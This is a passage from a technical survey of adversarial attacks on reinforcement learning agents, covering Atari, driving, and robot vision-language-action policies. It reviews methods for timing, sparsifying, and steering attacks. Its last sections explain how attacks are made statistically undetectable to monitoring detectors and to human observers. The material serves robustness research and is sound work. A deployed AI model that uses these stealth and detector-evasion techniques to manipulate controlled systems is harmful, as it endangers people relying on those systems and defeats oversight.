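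The difference is far more striking in TORCS, where the critical point attack used 1 frame and preference timing used about 80 of 400. Because the preference score needs discrete actions, Sun and colleagues trained a separate A3C victim with seven steering positions for this comparison. The critical point attack tended to strike near a corner, where the car was unstable. Preference timing tended to strike on a straight, where the victim strongly preferred its action because it could earn more reward. This is the same failure as in the example of the junction and the straight road.

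However, the two attacks differed in the actions they forced as well as in their timing. Preference timing, as Lin and colleagues designed it, forces the victim's least preferred action, while the critical point attack forces an action that the model predicts will be harmful. A fairer test would choose the action in the same way for both attacks and vary only the timing. It would also include random timing, since a single sharp turn at a random moment might sometimes crash the car.

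The critical point attack also uses much more information. Its function T encodes the prior knowledge that leaving the middle of the road is dangerous, or that a paddle far from the ball will miss. Sun and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but the predictions became less accurate further into the future. They trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames sampled during the victim's own training and tested it on another 5 million.

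For Atari, the model predicted the game's memory instead of its screen, because the screen does not directly provide quantities such as the ball's position. An attacker who can only see and alter the screen would first have to infer these quantities. The victim also chooses its actions from screens, and Sun and colleagues don't explain how they obtained its actions in predicted states that consisted only of memory values.

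In TORCS, the attack predicted with 81.5% accuracy whether a forced action would be critical. How good this is depends on how many of the tested actions were harmless. If 80% were, a model that labelled every action harmless would be almost as accurate.

Finally, the counts don't measure how much each frame changed. Sun and colleagues give no limit on the size of a change and rely on Carlini and Wagner's method to force the chosen action every time. With a tight limit, the attacker might be unable to force some of these actions and would then need to change more frames or different ones.

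### Steering the victim to a chosen state

An attacker can have aims other than lowering the return. In their 2017 paper on the strategically-timed attack, Lin and colleagues also described the enchanting attack, which tries to bring the victim to a particular state after H steps. An attacker could use it to make a self-driving car hit a particular obstacle.

The attack uses a video prediction model, which takes the current screen and a sequence of actions and predicts the resulting screen. The model learns from unlabelled video of the game and needs no information about the victim. The attacker then plans as follows:

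1. Draw 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predict the final screen for each.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose predicted screens are closest to the target screen in L2 distance.
3. Adjust the probabilities of the actions to match these 400, draw new sequences, and repeat for five rounds in total.
4. Take the best sequence and alter the current frame so that the victim takes its first action.
5. Observe the real next screen and plan again from there.

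Planning again after every action lets the attack recover if the victim doesn't take the intended action or the model's prediction is wrong. The attack perturbs every frame until the victim reaches the goal, so unlike the critical point attack, it doesn't reduce the number of frames attacked.

To test the attack, Lin and colleagues let the victim play to one of ten points in an episode, saved the game, and took H random actions. The screen they reached became the target. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack, and counted it as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target. When H was below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The success rate was lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the video predictions less accurate.

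This procedure guarantees that the target was reachable at least once, but it may make many targets easy. A paddle that makes 40 random moves up or down ends, on average, only about five moves from where it started. The L2 distance between screens also gives little weight to small objects, even if the attacker cares mainly about where one of them ends up. Lin and colleagues give no success rate for a victim that isn't attacked, so it is unclear how many targets it would have reached without the attack.

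### Why prediction limits the horizon

Small errors in a model of the environment can grow quickly as the attacker looks further ahead. Suppose the model adds an error e at every step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by g. After H steps, the error is

e(g^H − 1)/(g − 1)

With e = 0.01 and g = 1.1, this is 0.033 after three steps and 4.4 after 40. In its tests, the critical point attack predicts only two or three steps ahead, so it can work with a model that would be useless for the enchanting attack over 40 steps.

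Replanning from each real screen stops old errors from building up, and the predictions become easier as the goal gets closer. But the first actions still depend on long predictions, and a wrong action may put the target out of reach.

Random events are a different problem because a better model cannot remove them. If a new enemy has a 5% chance of appearing at each step, the chance that none appears is 86% over three steps but only 13% over 40. The critical point attack's model minimises squared error, so it also tends to predict the average of the possible futures. If an enemy is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, the prediction that minimises expected squared error places it in the middle, where it cannot appear.

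An attacker who knows the exact transition probabilities doesn't need to learn a model. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) used a model checker to calculate the effects of attacks in small environments. A model checker is a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a probabilistic system. The attacker can target events that the reward doesn't describe, such as a taxi running out of fuel with a passenger on board.

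Their main attack changes one observed number, such as the fuel level, at every step. The sign of the gradient determines the direction of the change, and the model checker is used to find which number most influences the event. For a stronger attack, they list every action that a permitted change to that number could cause in each state. The model checker then finds the choice that makes the event most likely. This is the same attacker's decision process as before, with the probability of an event replacing the return.

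Without an attack, the victim in the taxi example had a 0% probability of running out of fuel with a passenger on board. Changing the observed fuel level by up to 2 in the gradient's direction raised this probability to 25%, and the best choice of changes raised it to 100%. A gradient attack on all the observed numbers left it at 0%. But in a simulated electricity grid, the attack on all numbers raised the probability of a blackout far more than the gradient attack on one number did. The method also needs a complete model of the environment, which must be small enough for the checker to handle.

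### Making the victim follow another policy

CopyCAT avoids predicting the future by using a second trained policy as a guide. In each frame, the attacker looks up what the guide would do and makes the victim do the same. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, prepare one pattern of pixel changes, or mask, for each action a. They choose the mask δ_a to maximise

E[log π(a | o + δ_a, earlier frames)] − α‖δ_a‖₂ subject to ‖δ_a‖_∞ < ε

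where o is the latest frame and E is the average over 10,000 frames recorded from the victim's play. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, but describes this term as a way to keep the mask small.) The same mask is meant to cause its action on any screen, so a live attack only has to run the guide policy and add the right mask.

The attacker alters each frame before it enters the victim's stack, so the victim's input also contains the masks from the previous three frames, even if those masks were meant to cause different actions.

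Hussenot and colleagues tested whether this gives real control by trying to make weaker DQN policies follow a stronger "guide" policy trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. An attack that only confused the victim would probably not raise its score to the guide's level. In three Atari games (Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid), CopyCAT made the victim take the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the victim's score reached the guide's. A one-step gradient attack on the latest frame succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and did not raise the victim's score to the guide's in any of the games.

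In one setting, CopyCAT made the victim take the intended action 85% of the time, but the victim's score still fell short. If errors are independent, an attack with a 99% success rate per action causes ten intended actions in a row 90% of the time, while an attack with an 85% rate does so only 20% of the time. A success rate of 85% may therefore be strong for an attack on a classifier but can be too low to control a policy.

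*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* notes that prepared masks tend to be less effective than changes computed for each observation, but require no computation during the attack. CopyCAT did better than the one-step attack, which is consistent with this because a slower attack with many gradient steps per frame might have done better still. A preliminary version of CopyCAT without access to the victim's parameters also worked, but less well. It used four similar DQN policies to prepare the masks and queried the victim to select the best ones.

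CopyCAT isn't sparse in either sense, since its masks can change the whole screen and it applies one to every frame. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) includes an even simpler attack on policies for remote surgery, which prepares a single mask from the training data and the policy's parameters and adds it to every camera image. One mode of the attack disrupts the policy and another steers it, but a fixed mask can't switch between the actions the attacker wants, as CopyCAT does.

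### Learning the intended behaviour

CopyCAT needs a guide that already behaves as the attacker wants. Qiaoben and colleagues train one to earn the lowest possible return, but an attacker may want a behaviour that is hard to express as a reward. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, learn the guide from preferences. A judge sees two short stretches of behaviour, σ₀ and σ₁, and says which is closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model r̂ learns to predict these choices:

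P(σ₀ preferred) = exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁))

where R₀ and R₁ are the sums of r̂ over the two stretches. The guide policy trains on this reward. At the same time, an attacking network learns to alter the victim's observations so that its action probabilities match the guide's.

Bai and colleagues also train a function that weights each state in the attacker's training, so that the network learns most from the states that matter. The weights affect only training, and the finished attack still alters every observation.

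RAT was tested on simulated robot arms in 16 tasks, such as making an arm trained to open a window close it instead. It succeeded in 72.5% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task. The single-network learned attack described earlier reached at most 63% with the same learned reward, but it beat RAT in two tasks when given the true reward for the attacker's goal. The judge in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, so the results may be worse with human judges, who make mistakes.

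The guide policy accounted for most of the success. Without it, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 21.7% in one of four tasks and from 84.4% to zero in another. Removing the state weights lowered success by 1 to 11 percentage points in three tasks and raised it by 5 in the fourth. This is fairly weak evidence that identifying important states helped.

*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) also trains an attacker to bring the victim to a chosen goal, but the attacker changes the victim's actions after the policy selects them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to find an observation that causes the right action, but it needs access to the machine's controls.

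### Recent methods for finding critical states

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, compare critical states with randomly chosen ones, which most of the earlier work does not do. They train a small policy that receives the state and either keeps the victim's action or replaces it with a random one. This policy learns to minimize the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. The states where it replaces the action count as critical.

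They then replaced the victim's actions in these states and, for comparison, in an equal number of random states. The table shows how often the victim failed in three highway driving tasks and three simulated contests between two robots.

| Task | No replacement | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Blocking an opponent's way | 52% | 57% | 79% |
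| Penalty kicks | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Merging from a ramp | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving the highway | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Another car cutting in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Replacements in critical states raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 6 points in random states. This is good evidence that a learned rule can find states where replacements cause more failures, though some of the gap may come from choosing consecutive states, as with Kos and Song's value threshold.

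Like the highest-minus-average Q-value, the method measures the harm from a random action. If one action out of 20 is disastrous and the rest are harmless, a random action will usually do no damage, so the method may overlook the state even though an attacker who could force the disastrous action would want to attack in that state.

In Jiang and colleagues' actual attack, the attacker controls another robot or car in the same environment and can affect the victim only through that robot or car's behavior. It doesn't replace the victim's actions or alter its observations. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) introduced this kind of attack on policies trained to play against opponents. The attackers often fell to the ground in contorted positions instead of competing normally, yet they reliably beat the victims after less than 3% as much training as the victims had.

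Jiang and colleagues first use a large language model to write a reward for the attacker. They then train the attacker further, with an extra reward for causing large changes in the victim's actions through small changes to its observations. The extra reward applies only in critical states. This second stage raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points across three attacks and six tasks. They don't compare this stage with the same amount of extra training focused on random states, so some of the gain may come from training for longer.

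An attacker who alters observations can also use predictions without access to the victim's network. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has only recordings of the robot's task being done safely. The attacker builds a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints from these recordings, and uses both to search for a harmful change at each control step. The attack's budget limits the size of each change but not the number of altered frames. Xiong and Chang's learned attack on driving policies (2026) does limit that number.

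## Changing a few pixels in a few frames

The timing attacks described so far limit how many frames the attacker alters, but they can change every pixel in those frames. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the attacker alters only some of the frames and changes between one and ten pixels in each of them. It can query the policy and read its action probabilities, but cannot compute gradients.

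### Searching until the action changes

For each frame it attacks, the method looks for a change δ that maximises

D = max_{j≠o} π(j|s + δ) − π(o|s + δ)

where o is the action the policy prefers without the attack. This is the margin with its sign reversed. D is positive exactly when another action has become more likely than o, so if the policy always takes its most likely action, a positive D means that the action has changed.

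Measuring how far the action probabilities move gives no such guarantee. An attack that changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 moves them by 0.6 in total, but the policy still takes the first action. An attack that changes them from 0.51, 0.49 and 0 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0 moves them by only 0.04, but the policy switches to the second action.

A positive D doesn't guarantee a loss of return. In Pong, an attack can count as a success even if it only replaces one action that moves the paddle up with another that does the same. If the policy samples from its probabilities, it may also still take action o.

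The attack describes each changed pixel by three whole numbers: two coordinates and a change in brightness. It then runs a genetic algorithm:

1. Create ten random candidates and query the policy with each.
2. Keep the two with the highest D.
3. Make eight new candidates, half by joining parts of two existing ones and half by adding random noise to an existing one.
4. Repeat until D is positive or the search has used 400 queries.

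This search uses far fewer queries than the one-pixel attack on classifiers, which uses 400 in every generation. A single pixel has 7,056 possible positions and 255 other brightness levels, which gives about 1.8 million possible changes. The search tests at most 0.02% of them, so when it fails, a change that would have worked may still exist.

### Attacking only when the policy is confident

To choose frames, Qu and colleagues use the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its largest possible value:

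ζ(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log m

where m is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the policy is certain of one action and 1 if all actions are equally likely. With six actions, a policy that gives one of them a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01 has an entropy of 0.16. The attacker alters a frame only if ζ(s) is below a threshold. In Pong, the entropy was low when the ball was near the paddle and close to 1 when it was far away.

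This rule has the same weaknesses as preference timing, and a tight pixel limit makes one of them worse. When the policy is nearly certain, D starts close to −1, and the attack has to make up the whole difference by changing only a few pixels.

For DQN, the attack turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the threshold hard to compare across training methods. Suppose the best of six actions has a Q-value 1 higher than all the others. With a softmax temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.94. If the difference is only 0.1, the entropy is 0.9996. With differences this small, few frames fall below most thresholds, however clear the best action is. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues found that the DQN policy's return in Pong and Seaquest stayed fairly stable until the threshold was close to 1. They attribute this to the small number of attacked frames, so the stable return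 is not evidence that DQN resists the attack better.

### Results on six Atari games

The experiments covered Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Q*bert and Beam Rider. For each game, Qu and colleagues took policies from a public collection. The policies all had the same network design and had been trained for 40 million steps with DQN, PPO, A2C or ACKTR. A2C is a close relative of A3C, and ACKTR is an actor-critic method that uses estimates of curvature to improve its updates.

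The main results are averages over 30 runs. These runs repeat the attack but apparently not the training, so a difference between two training methods could come from the particular policies in the collection.

| Victim | Pixels changed | Frames attacked | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all four policies | 1 | Entropy below the average | not stated | Less than half |
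| Q*bert, DQN | 2 | Entropy below the average | 10,000 | 0 |
| Q*bert, PPO | 4 | Entropy below about 0.6 | 14,000 | 2,000 |
| Breakout, PPO, A2C and ACKTR | 4 | Entropy below about 0.3 | not stated | 0 |
| Breakout, DQN | 1 | About 6 of 535 | 224 | 13.7 |

In most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to ruin the policies almost completely. A high score without an attack did not indicate robustness. In Space Invaders, A2C scored higher than DQN without an attack, but its score fell faster as the number of changed pixels grew.

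Only the last row combines one pixel with very few frames. In the first two rows, the threshold was the average entropy of all frames, which may have selected a large share of the episode's frames. Qu and colleagues illustrate the last row's test only for Breakout, but report similar trends in the other games. In Breakout, the PPO policy also lost much of its return, with 27 frames attacked.

The experiments did not compare the entropy rule with random timing at the same attack rate. They therefore show that changing a few pixels in a few frames can be enough, but not that low entropy is a good way to choose those frames.

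### Reusing the previous solution

An Atari policy that acts on every fourth screen makes about 15 decisions per second. An attacker who needs 400 queries for each decision would have to make about 6,000 queries per second in a live game, because they cannot pause it during the search as an experimenter can.

Qu and colleagues therefore tested a warm start, which adds the best change from the previous attacked frame to the initial candidates. They picked four frames at random in each game and ran the search ten times with the warm start and ten times without it. The warm start generally made the search much faster. On some frames, the search took far longer from a random start or never made D positive. In some cases, the change from the previous attacked frame worked without any search.

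This works because successive inputs are similar. Two consecutive stacks share three of their four frames, and the new frame usually differs only where something has moved. A pixel that made D clearly positive a moment ago will often do so again. An attacker can't rely on this with independent photographs, because the next one may show a different object in a different place.

The benefit probably shrinks when attacked frames are far apart, because more of the screen has changed. Each search can therefore take more computation when only a few frames may be attacked. The entropy rule may reduce this problem, because the policy can be confident for several frames in a row, such as when the ball approaches the paddle.

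Unlike CopyCAT's prepared masks, the warm start keeps the pixel count low and needs only a solution from earlier in the same game.

### What the percentages count

Qu and colleagues describe one pixel as about 0.01% of the input state. A single frame has 7,056 pixels, so one pixel is 0.014% of a frame. But the policy's input is a stack of four frames, so one changed value is 0.0035% of the input. If the attack changes the same position in all four frames, the share is 0.014%, but four values have changed. The method specifies each pixel's coordinates but not its frame. The difference could affect the policy, since a dot in all four frames looks like a stationary object and a dot in one frame looks like a flash.

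Each pixel in the policy's input also covers nearly five pixels of the game's screen, because the screen image is shrunk before the policy receives it.

The attack rate of 1% has a different problem, which is that successful attacks shorten the game. In Breakout, for example, a player who misses the ball loses one of five lives. Qu and colleagues found in all six games that the total number of frames fell as the number of attacked frames rose. They don't say whether 535 is the average length with or without the attack. If games under attack last 535 frames and normal games last three times as long, six altered frames are 1.1% of an attacked game and 0.4% of a normal one.

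A game that ends early also contains fewer frames to attack, so with an entropy threshold, a low count of altered frames can result from the attack's success. Counting altered frames per lost life would partly correct for this. Six frames over five lives is 1.2 per life, fewer than the two that the critical point attack needed in Breakout, although the attack may not have caused all five losses.

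Breakout also favours the attacker. Losing the last life removes all later reward, whereas missing the ball in Pong loses one point and play continues. Breakout's ball covers only a few pixels of the shrunken screen, so one bright pixel may look like a second ball. A single pixel is a much smaller part of any object in a large colour photograph, and the one-pixel attack made classifiers mislabel far fewer ImageNet pictures than small CIFAR-10 pictures.

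### World-model agents attacked at intervals

Newer agents often learn a world model, a network that predicts how their surroundings will change. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attacks one such agent, DreamerV3, on 26 Atari games. It also uses a kind of warm start, but carries over attack settings from similar tasks instead of pixel changes from earlier frames. Its attacks can change every pixel, with a limit on the change to each value, so they don't show whether DreamerV3 would withstand an attack like Qu and colleagues'.

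*ARB4WM* limits how many frames the attack changes, but not how many pixels it changes in each one. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family, which combine each new image with a recurrent memory of earlier images. An altered image can therefore distort the memory and affect decisions after the attack has stopped.

The benchmark attacks every second, fourth or sixth frame, or only one half of the episode. Its white-box attacks include the value attack, which lowers the agent's estimate of future reward, and the dynamics attack, which makes the memory's prediction conflict with the current image. The table gives results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average in the main tests. Each figure is the average return on four control tasks as the L-infinity limit rises from 0 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

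| Frames attacked | Random noise | Dynamics attack | Value attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.607 | 0.442 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.763 | 0.678 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.737 |
| Every second | 0.922 | 0.804 | 0.678 |
| Every fourth | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| Every sixth | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.940 |

Attacking fewer frames reduces the damage more than proportionally. If the return without an attack is about 0.96, the value attack lowers it by 0.52 when it alters every frame but by only 0.02 when it alters every sixth, so altering 17% of the frames does about 4% of the damage. The dynamics attack on every fourth frame does no more harm than random noise. The clean images in between seem to correct the memory before errors build up.

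These results apply to evenly spaced attacks, which did badly in the simplified Pong game. *ARB4WM* doesn't test whether choosing when to attack could do more damage at the same rate.

Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second half. *ARB4WM* attributes this to the recurrent memory, which carries early errors forward. But an early attack can also have lasting physical effects. If it makes a robot fall, the robot has to get up again even if its memory is accurate. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could replace the agent's memory with an accurate one when the attack stops and see how much of the later damage disappears.

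### Errors that remain in the physical state

An experiment on robot arms shows that such damage can last even when the policy's memory doesn't contribute to it. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They added a 50 by 50 pixel patch, about 5% of the image, to both camera views, then removed it and let the policy continue with the same number of steps left as in an episode without an attack.

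The researchers attacked OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions in blocks of eight, on a set of long simulated tasks. When they removed the patch five blocks (two seconds) after it began to affect the model's actions, the robot completed the task in only 36.2% of episodes. It succeeded in all the matched episodes without a patch and in 95.7% of those with a random patch of the same size.

As with attacks on games, the damage depends on which wrong actions the attacker causes; the size of the action errors doesn't explain the difference. When Wu and colleagues added equally large errors in random directions, the robot still succeeded in 89.9% of episodes, and in 87.0% when the random direction stayed fixed throughout an episode.

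Wu and colleagues resumed each episode by restoring the simulator, the robot's controller and the latest observation. Replays from these saved points reproduced the original actions exactly, so the actions didn't depend on any other memory of the attack. The lasting effect must therefore have come from the altered positions of the robot and objects. Lasting damage alone is thus not evidence that memory played a role in the Dreamer agents, although it may have.

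### Limiting pixels or frames on robot policies

Attacks on vision-language-action policies have limited either the changed area or the number of frames. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) limits the area. The attacker knows the part of the policy that processes images, but not the part that chooses actions. At every step, the attack pushes the image features away from their normal values, and one version updates only the 10% of image patches the policy attends to most.

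With a limit of 4/255 per colour value and six gradient steps, this version made OpenVLA fail every task in four sets of simulated tasks. Without an attack, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time. With four gradient steps, restricting the updates to a tenth of the patches barely changed the failure rate, which was 91.4% of episodes, compared with 90.7% when the attack could update the whole image.

This limit is much looser than Qu and colleagues'. A tenth of a 16 by 16 grid is about 25 patches, which contain some 4,900 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The printed algorithm starts by adding random noise to the whole image and applies the mask only to the later updates. Unless the implementation also masks the initial noise, nearly every pixel changes slightly. The attack starts from scratch at every step. Successive camera images are similar, so starting from the previous step's result might save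 time.

*ANNIE* limits how many frames the attack alters but lets it change the whole image in each one. In one scenario, its adaptive attack altered an average of one frame in every 3.05 and made the robot break a safety rule in every test. Attacking every frame did the same. Attacking every third frame succeeded less often, even though it altered almost the same share of frames. This is direct evidence that timing matters, but it comes from a single scenario with about 20 test sequences. That scenario was also easy for the attacker, as it was one of only two out of nine in which attacking every frame always succeeded against this policy.

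The adaptive attack concentrates on the start of a movement, when it can change the movement's direction, whereas the best time to attack in the simplified Pong game was the very end. The best time therefore depends on how well the policy recovers from early mistakes.

*Tex3D* (2026) also gives more weight to critical moments, such as when the robot begins to grasp an object, but only while designing a misleading texture for that object. The finished texture is present at other moments too and is meant to affect the whole movement.

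Attack rates for these robots are also hard to compare with those for Atari. As the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains, many of these policies choose a series of actions from one image and don't process another until the series is finished. With eight actions per image, a policy uses only 50 images in 400 steps. If the camera records one frame per step, altering five of those images affects 10% of the policy's observations but only 1.25% of the camera frames. Altering a frame that the policy doesn't use has no effect, so an attack at fixed intervals could miss most of the frames the policy does use.

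No published study appears to have attacked a vision-language-action policy by changing only one or a few individual pixels, or by limiting both the number of pixels and the number of frames changed. The same seems to be true of world-model agents. Qu and colleagues' 2019 results on Atari policies remain the main evidence for attacks that are sparse in both pixels and frames.

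## Hiding an attack across a whole sequence

A classifier processes each picture separately, so an attack on it is hidden if nobody notices anything odd in that picture. A policy processes a long series of frames and also has access to the actions it took between them. An attacker can therefore make every frame look normal and still be caught, because the frames don't match what the victim's actions should have produced. For example, if the Pong victim moves its paddle up and the next frame shows the paddle lower down, the mismatch can reveal the attack even though the frame is an ordinary picture of Pong.

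### Three meanings of "hidden"

An attack on a policy can be hidden in at least three ways. The change to each frame may be small, the attacker may alter only a few frames, or the whole sequence of observations and actions may be statistically like one from an unattacked episode. An attack can easily have one of these properties without the others:

| Attack | Small change per frame | Few frames altered | Statistically normal sequence |
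|---|---|---|---|
| Add faint noise to every Atari frame | Yes | No | No |
| Replace one frame with a real one from ten steps earlier | No | Yes | No |
| Show the victim a plausible but false game throughout | No | No | Yes |

The faint noise fails the third test because Atari games draw flat areas in a single colour. A background that varies by one brightness step never occurs in normal play, so a program can detect it even if no person would. In the second row, every frame is real, but moving objects jump back to an earlier position and then forward again. Xiong and Chang's attack on driving policies uses old sensor data in this way.

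### Limiting how fast the change can change

One way to make an attack less abrupt is to limit how much the perturbation may differ from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add such a limit to the usual one on size:

‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_(t+1) − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Here δ_t is the change to the observation at step t. Liang and colleagues add the second limit more for realism than for stealth, since a wind that blows hard from one side is unlikely to blow hard from the other a moment later. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, this limit has no effect, because two permitted changes can never differ by more than 2ε. They mostly set ε̄ to ε/5.

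This setting conflicts with the goal of altering few frames. Starting from a clean frame, the attacker can use a fifth of full strength on the first altered frame, two fifths on the second, and so on. Reaching full strength for one frame and fading out again takes nine altered frames. An attacker who alters a single isolated frame can use only a fifth of full strength.

Even so, the limit can make learned attacks stronger. Against one robot policy trained to resist attacks, Liang and colleagues found that the attack did less damage as they loosened ε̄. The learned attackers must have searched the larger space poorly, as did the L1 attacks on classifiers that worked better with a cap.

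*TCRL* (2026) uses a limit that adapts to the size of the previous perturbation, so the attacker can build up to stronger changes over time.

Neither rule makes the sequence consistent with the dynamics. If the attacker shifts a stationary robot's observed position a little more at each step, the robot will appear to drift.

### Matching the statistics of normal play

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit the detectability of the sequence directly. Let τ be everything the victim observes and does in an episode. P_clean(τ) is the probability of that sequence without an attack, and P_attack(τ) is its probability under the attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

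KL(P_clean ‖ P_attack) = Σ_τ P_clean(τ) · ln(P_clean(τ) / P_attack(τ))

An illusory attack minimises the victim's expected return while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An attack that changes observations but has zero divergence is a perfect illusory attack, and no detector that relies on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

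A one-step example from Franzmeyer and colleagues shows what an attacker gives up by staying hidden. An episode starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state, picks one of two actions, and receives a reward. Suppose the right action earns 2 in A and 1/2 in B, and the wrong action earns nothing. These values reproduce the returns they report. Without an attack, the expected return is 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1.

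An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. To keep the frequencies normal, the attacker can still show B whenever the true state is A, where the most reward is at stake, and show A in half of the episodes that start in B. In the other half, which is a third of all episodes, the victim sees B correctly and earns 1/2, so the return is 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6.

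An attacker willing to take some risk can choose something in between:

| Attack | Lies in state A | Lies in state B | Share of episodes showing A | Return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory | 100% | 50% | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Partly hidden | 100% | 75% | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.06 |
| Full deception | 100% | 100% | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 |

Most of the damage is available for free here. Going from undetectable to full deception only lowers the return by another 1/6.

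The victim needs many episodes to detect even full deception. Seeing A doubles the odds that an attack is under way, and seeing B halves them. Under full deception, A appears twice as often as B, so the odds double about once every three episodes. Getting from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 20 episodes on average under full deception and almost 80 under the partly hidden attack, while the perfect illusory attack leaves the odds unchanged however many episodes the victim sees.

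Keeping the divergence small but nonzero limits how often an attack can be caught across all episodes, but not how obvious it is in the episodes attacked. Suppose an attacker leaves 95% of episodes alone and shows impossible screens in the rest. Each normal sequence is then 95% as likely as before, so the divergence is −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. Yet anyone who sees an attacked episode will notice at once.

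### Tests against a detector and against people

In longer tasks, a perfect illusory attack can show the victim an entire imaginary episode. In CartPole, a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright. If the pole starts leaning slightly left, the attacker shows it leaning slightly right. The attacker then simulates how this imaginary pole would respond to each of the victim's actions and shows the result. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. Since the pole is equally likely to start on either side, the observations follow exactly the same distribution as in normal play.

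Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this attack on four simulated control tasks, along with a learned illusory attack that permits a little divergence. They compared both with Zhang and colleagues' earlier learned attack, which doesn't account for detectability. The victim had a detector that learned to predict each next state from the current state and action, then added up the evidence from prediction errors over the episode. The researchers set the detector to raise a false alarm in 3% of clean episodes. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the share of episodes flagged.

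| Task | No attack | Earlier learned attack | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The earlier attack and the learned illusory attack had the same limit on the size of each change, while the perfect attack had none. When the limit was a quarter as large, the detector still caught earlier attacks in 76% to 100% of episodes, but caught the learned illusory attack in at most 1.5%. It caught one of the earlier attacks on CartPole 87% of the time, although that attack only reduced the reward from 500 to 485. Small changes alone therefore don't hide an attack from a detector that knows the dynamics.

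Staying hidden reduces an attack's damage much more in some tasks than in others. The reduction is close to zero in CartPole, but in Hopper the perfect attack removed less than a third of the reward. That attack shows the victim a mirror image of the starting state and relies on the victim's actions being wrong for the real situation, without being optimized to cause harm.

The results for the learned attack apply mainly to this detector, because the researchers tuned the permitted divergence to the detector's sensitivity on each task. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of the clean episodes but none of the attacked ones. The attacked sequences were apparently more regular than normal play, so a detector that also flagged overly predictable sequences might have caught the attack.

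Ten graduate students then watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and said whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. They flagged 81% of clips of the earlier learned attack, 32% of clips of the learned illusory attack and 34% of clean clips, so they could not tell the illusory attack from normal play. Unlike some studies of visible changes to images, this one reports the false alarms. But it collected only slightly more than 100 judgements of each kind, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The CartPole clips were also just ten frames long, which left the students little time to notice anything.

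All of these tests used simulations in which the attacker knew exactly how the environment responds to each action. A real attacker would have to learn a model of these responses, and errors in the model would produce observations that don't quite match how the environment behaves.

The theory also assumes that the victim cannot see its rewards while it acts. In the one-step example, a victim that received a reward of zero after choosing the right action for the displayed state could detect that something was wrong. Similarly, in CartPole, the real episode ends when the real pole falls, after about 30 steps instead of 500, while the imaginary pole may still look upright. A detector that scores individual steps won't catch this mismatch, and the attack has already succeeded by then.

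An attacker facing a victim that monitors its reward may try to keep the reward high. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study policies that maximise reward subject to a limit on some cost, such as collisions. They call an attack reward-stealthy if it does not lower the reward, and one of their attacks tries to raise it. If the policy is already the best one within the cost limit, any behaviour that earns more reward must break the limit. The attack might make a car reach its destination faster by driving dangerously. It stays hidden only if the victim monitors its reward but not its costs. The definition also does not require the observations to be consistent with one another.

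### False histories on a screen

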